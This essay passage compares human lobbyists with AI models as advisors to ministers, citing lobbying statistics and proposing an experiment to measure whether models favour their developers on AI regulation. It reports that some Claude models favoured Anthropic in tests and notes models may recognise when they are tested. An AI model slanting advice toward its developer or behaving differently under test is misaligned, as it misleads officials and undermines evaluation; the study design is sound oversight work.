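These figures include anyone who raised AI, so they don't show how often AI companies themselves met ministers. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hospitals, banks and film studios have had reasons to discuss AI with the government, so some of the increase would have happened even if AI companies had never asked for a meeting.

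In 63% of the 103 meetings in Scotland since 2022, people argued for more use of AI or more of the infrastructure it needs. They discussed its risks in 9%, and the rest were neutral. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found a similar imbalance in lobbying of the UK government about data centres. Businesses made up 79% of the organisations involved, and records showed only two community groups and no environmental organisations meeting ministers.

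The true number of contacts is probably higher. UK ministers don't have to report lobbying by WhatsApp, email or unplanned phone call, and their special advisers don't have to declare any contact with lobbyists. Transparency International UK cites a Guardian report that the prime minister's business adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. The count doesn't include these meetings. In Scotland, lobbyists must declare video calls unless they turn their cameras off.

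### Channel by channel

| Channel | Human advisors and lobbyists | AI advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Industry briefs and ready-made bills fill gaps left by missing staff | Training text and search results may contain the same material |
| Careers | Officials may want industry jobs, and former staff sell access | The model has no career, but its developers and readers do |
| Money | Donations, hospitality and consultancy work | The provider sells to the government and lobbies it |
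| Reach | Many lobbies, which sometimes oppose each other | The same lean in every office that uses the model |
| Testing | Slow, and people know they are being tested | Thousands of questions, though a model may recognise a test |
| Penalties | Dismissal, professional discipline or a lost reputation | A lost contract for the provider |

An AI advisor therefore looks like an improvement for a thinly staffed office that now relies on a lobbyist's brief, provided the subject, such as asbestos claims, doesn't affect the AI company. Replacing a department's own specialist is harder to justify, because the specialist can face discipline and may know which published studies the industry paid for.

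Lobbyists also know things that no model can find, such as what a safety rule would cost a particular factory, so officials should still consult them. An official could then ask a model what a lobbyist's brief leaves out. This would give her the lobbyist's private knowledge and some protection against his choice of what to include.

### Advice on regulating AI companies

The comparison is least favourable to AI when the question is how to regulate its makers. Shulman himself says that if a minister asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it proposes rules that suit OpenAI, she might well doubt whether she can trust the answer. That doubt is reasonable because, as described earlier, Betley and colleagues found that some Claude models favoured Anthropic in several tests.

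When a rule affects only one AI company, consulting a rival's model helps a government avoid biased advice. This helps much less if the rule would cost all AI companies money, because the rival would then share the same interest. An open-weight model doesn't avoid the problem either, since its developer would have views on any rule about releasing parameters.

Stigler's theory suggests that a captured model might argue for strict regulation when strict rules would protect its developer from competition. Suppose a minister is considering a licence that costs £5 million for each new frontier model. A company with revenue of £10 billion would hardly notice the expense, but the fee might deter a new competitor. If the large company's model recommended the licence, the advice could sound responsible and still serve the company. The licence might also be good policy, so testers can't treat support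 for strict rules as proof of either capture or independence.

Human advice is at its weakest on AI policy too. Officials depend on AI companies for much of their technical information, some may hope to work for those companies, and ministers want their investment. The Scottish figures suggest that a minister who relied on her meetings would hear one discussion of AI's risks for every seven arguments for more AI.

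### An experiment to compare them

Forethought's essay suggests checking whether a model becomes more evasive, or relies on different sources, when an otherwise similar question involves its developer's business. Researchers could extend this test to people. They could invent 12 rules, such as a duty to report accidents or an audit before sale, and write two versions of a short evidence file for each. Both versions would give the same costs, benefits and accident figures, but one would apply the rule to AI developers and the other to makers of medical devices.

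Civil servants, AI company lobbyists and models from several providers would each write one-page briefings and score the case for each rule from 0 to 100. No person would see both versions of the same rule, and no model would see both in the same conversation. Half the rules should favour large companies over small ones, so that the researchers could detect a lean towards either strict or light rules. Markers would also read copies of the briefings with the industry's name blanked out and record which of the file's ten main facts each one included.

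Suppose lobbyists scored the AI versions 25 points lower on average, models 8 points lower and civil servants 3 points lower. The models would then lean towards AI developers more than the civil servants did, but far less than the lobbyists did. The civil servants' gap is a useful baseline because there may be good reasons to regulate AI and medical devices differently.

If scores typically varied by about 20 points, detecting an eight-point gap within one group would take about 100 briefings on each version. Fifty civil servants could write four each, although the researchers would need more people if scores from the same person tended to be similar. The models could write thousands, enough to also test whether their advice changed when the rule hurt their own developer more than its rivals.

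The lobbyists might write more fairly than usual if they know they are in a study. Paying recently retired lobbyists to argue for their old clients would reduce this problem. The models might also detect the experiment, so the researchers should make the files look like ordinary departmental papers.

Equal treatment of the two industries wouldn't prove that the advice was good, since an advisor could be equally wrong about both. To meet Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, the researchers would publish what they thought the evidence in each file supported before collecting any briefings, so that critics could dispute it. An AI company shouldn't fund the work or choose the rules. If the models leaned as far as the lobbyists, a ministry drafting an AI law should treat the models' briefings as submissions from the industry.
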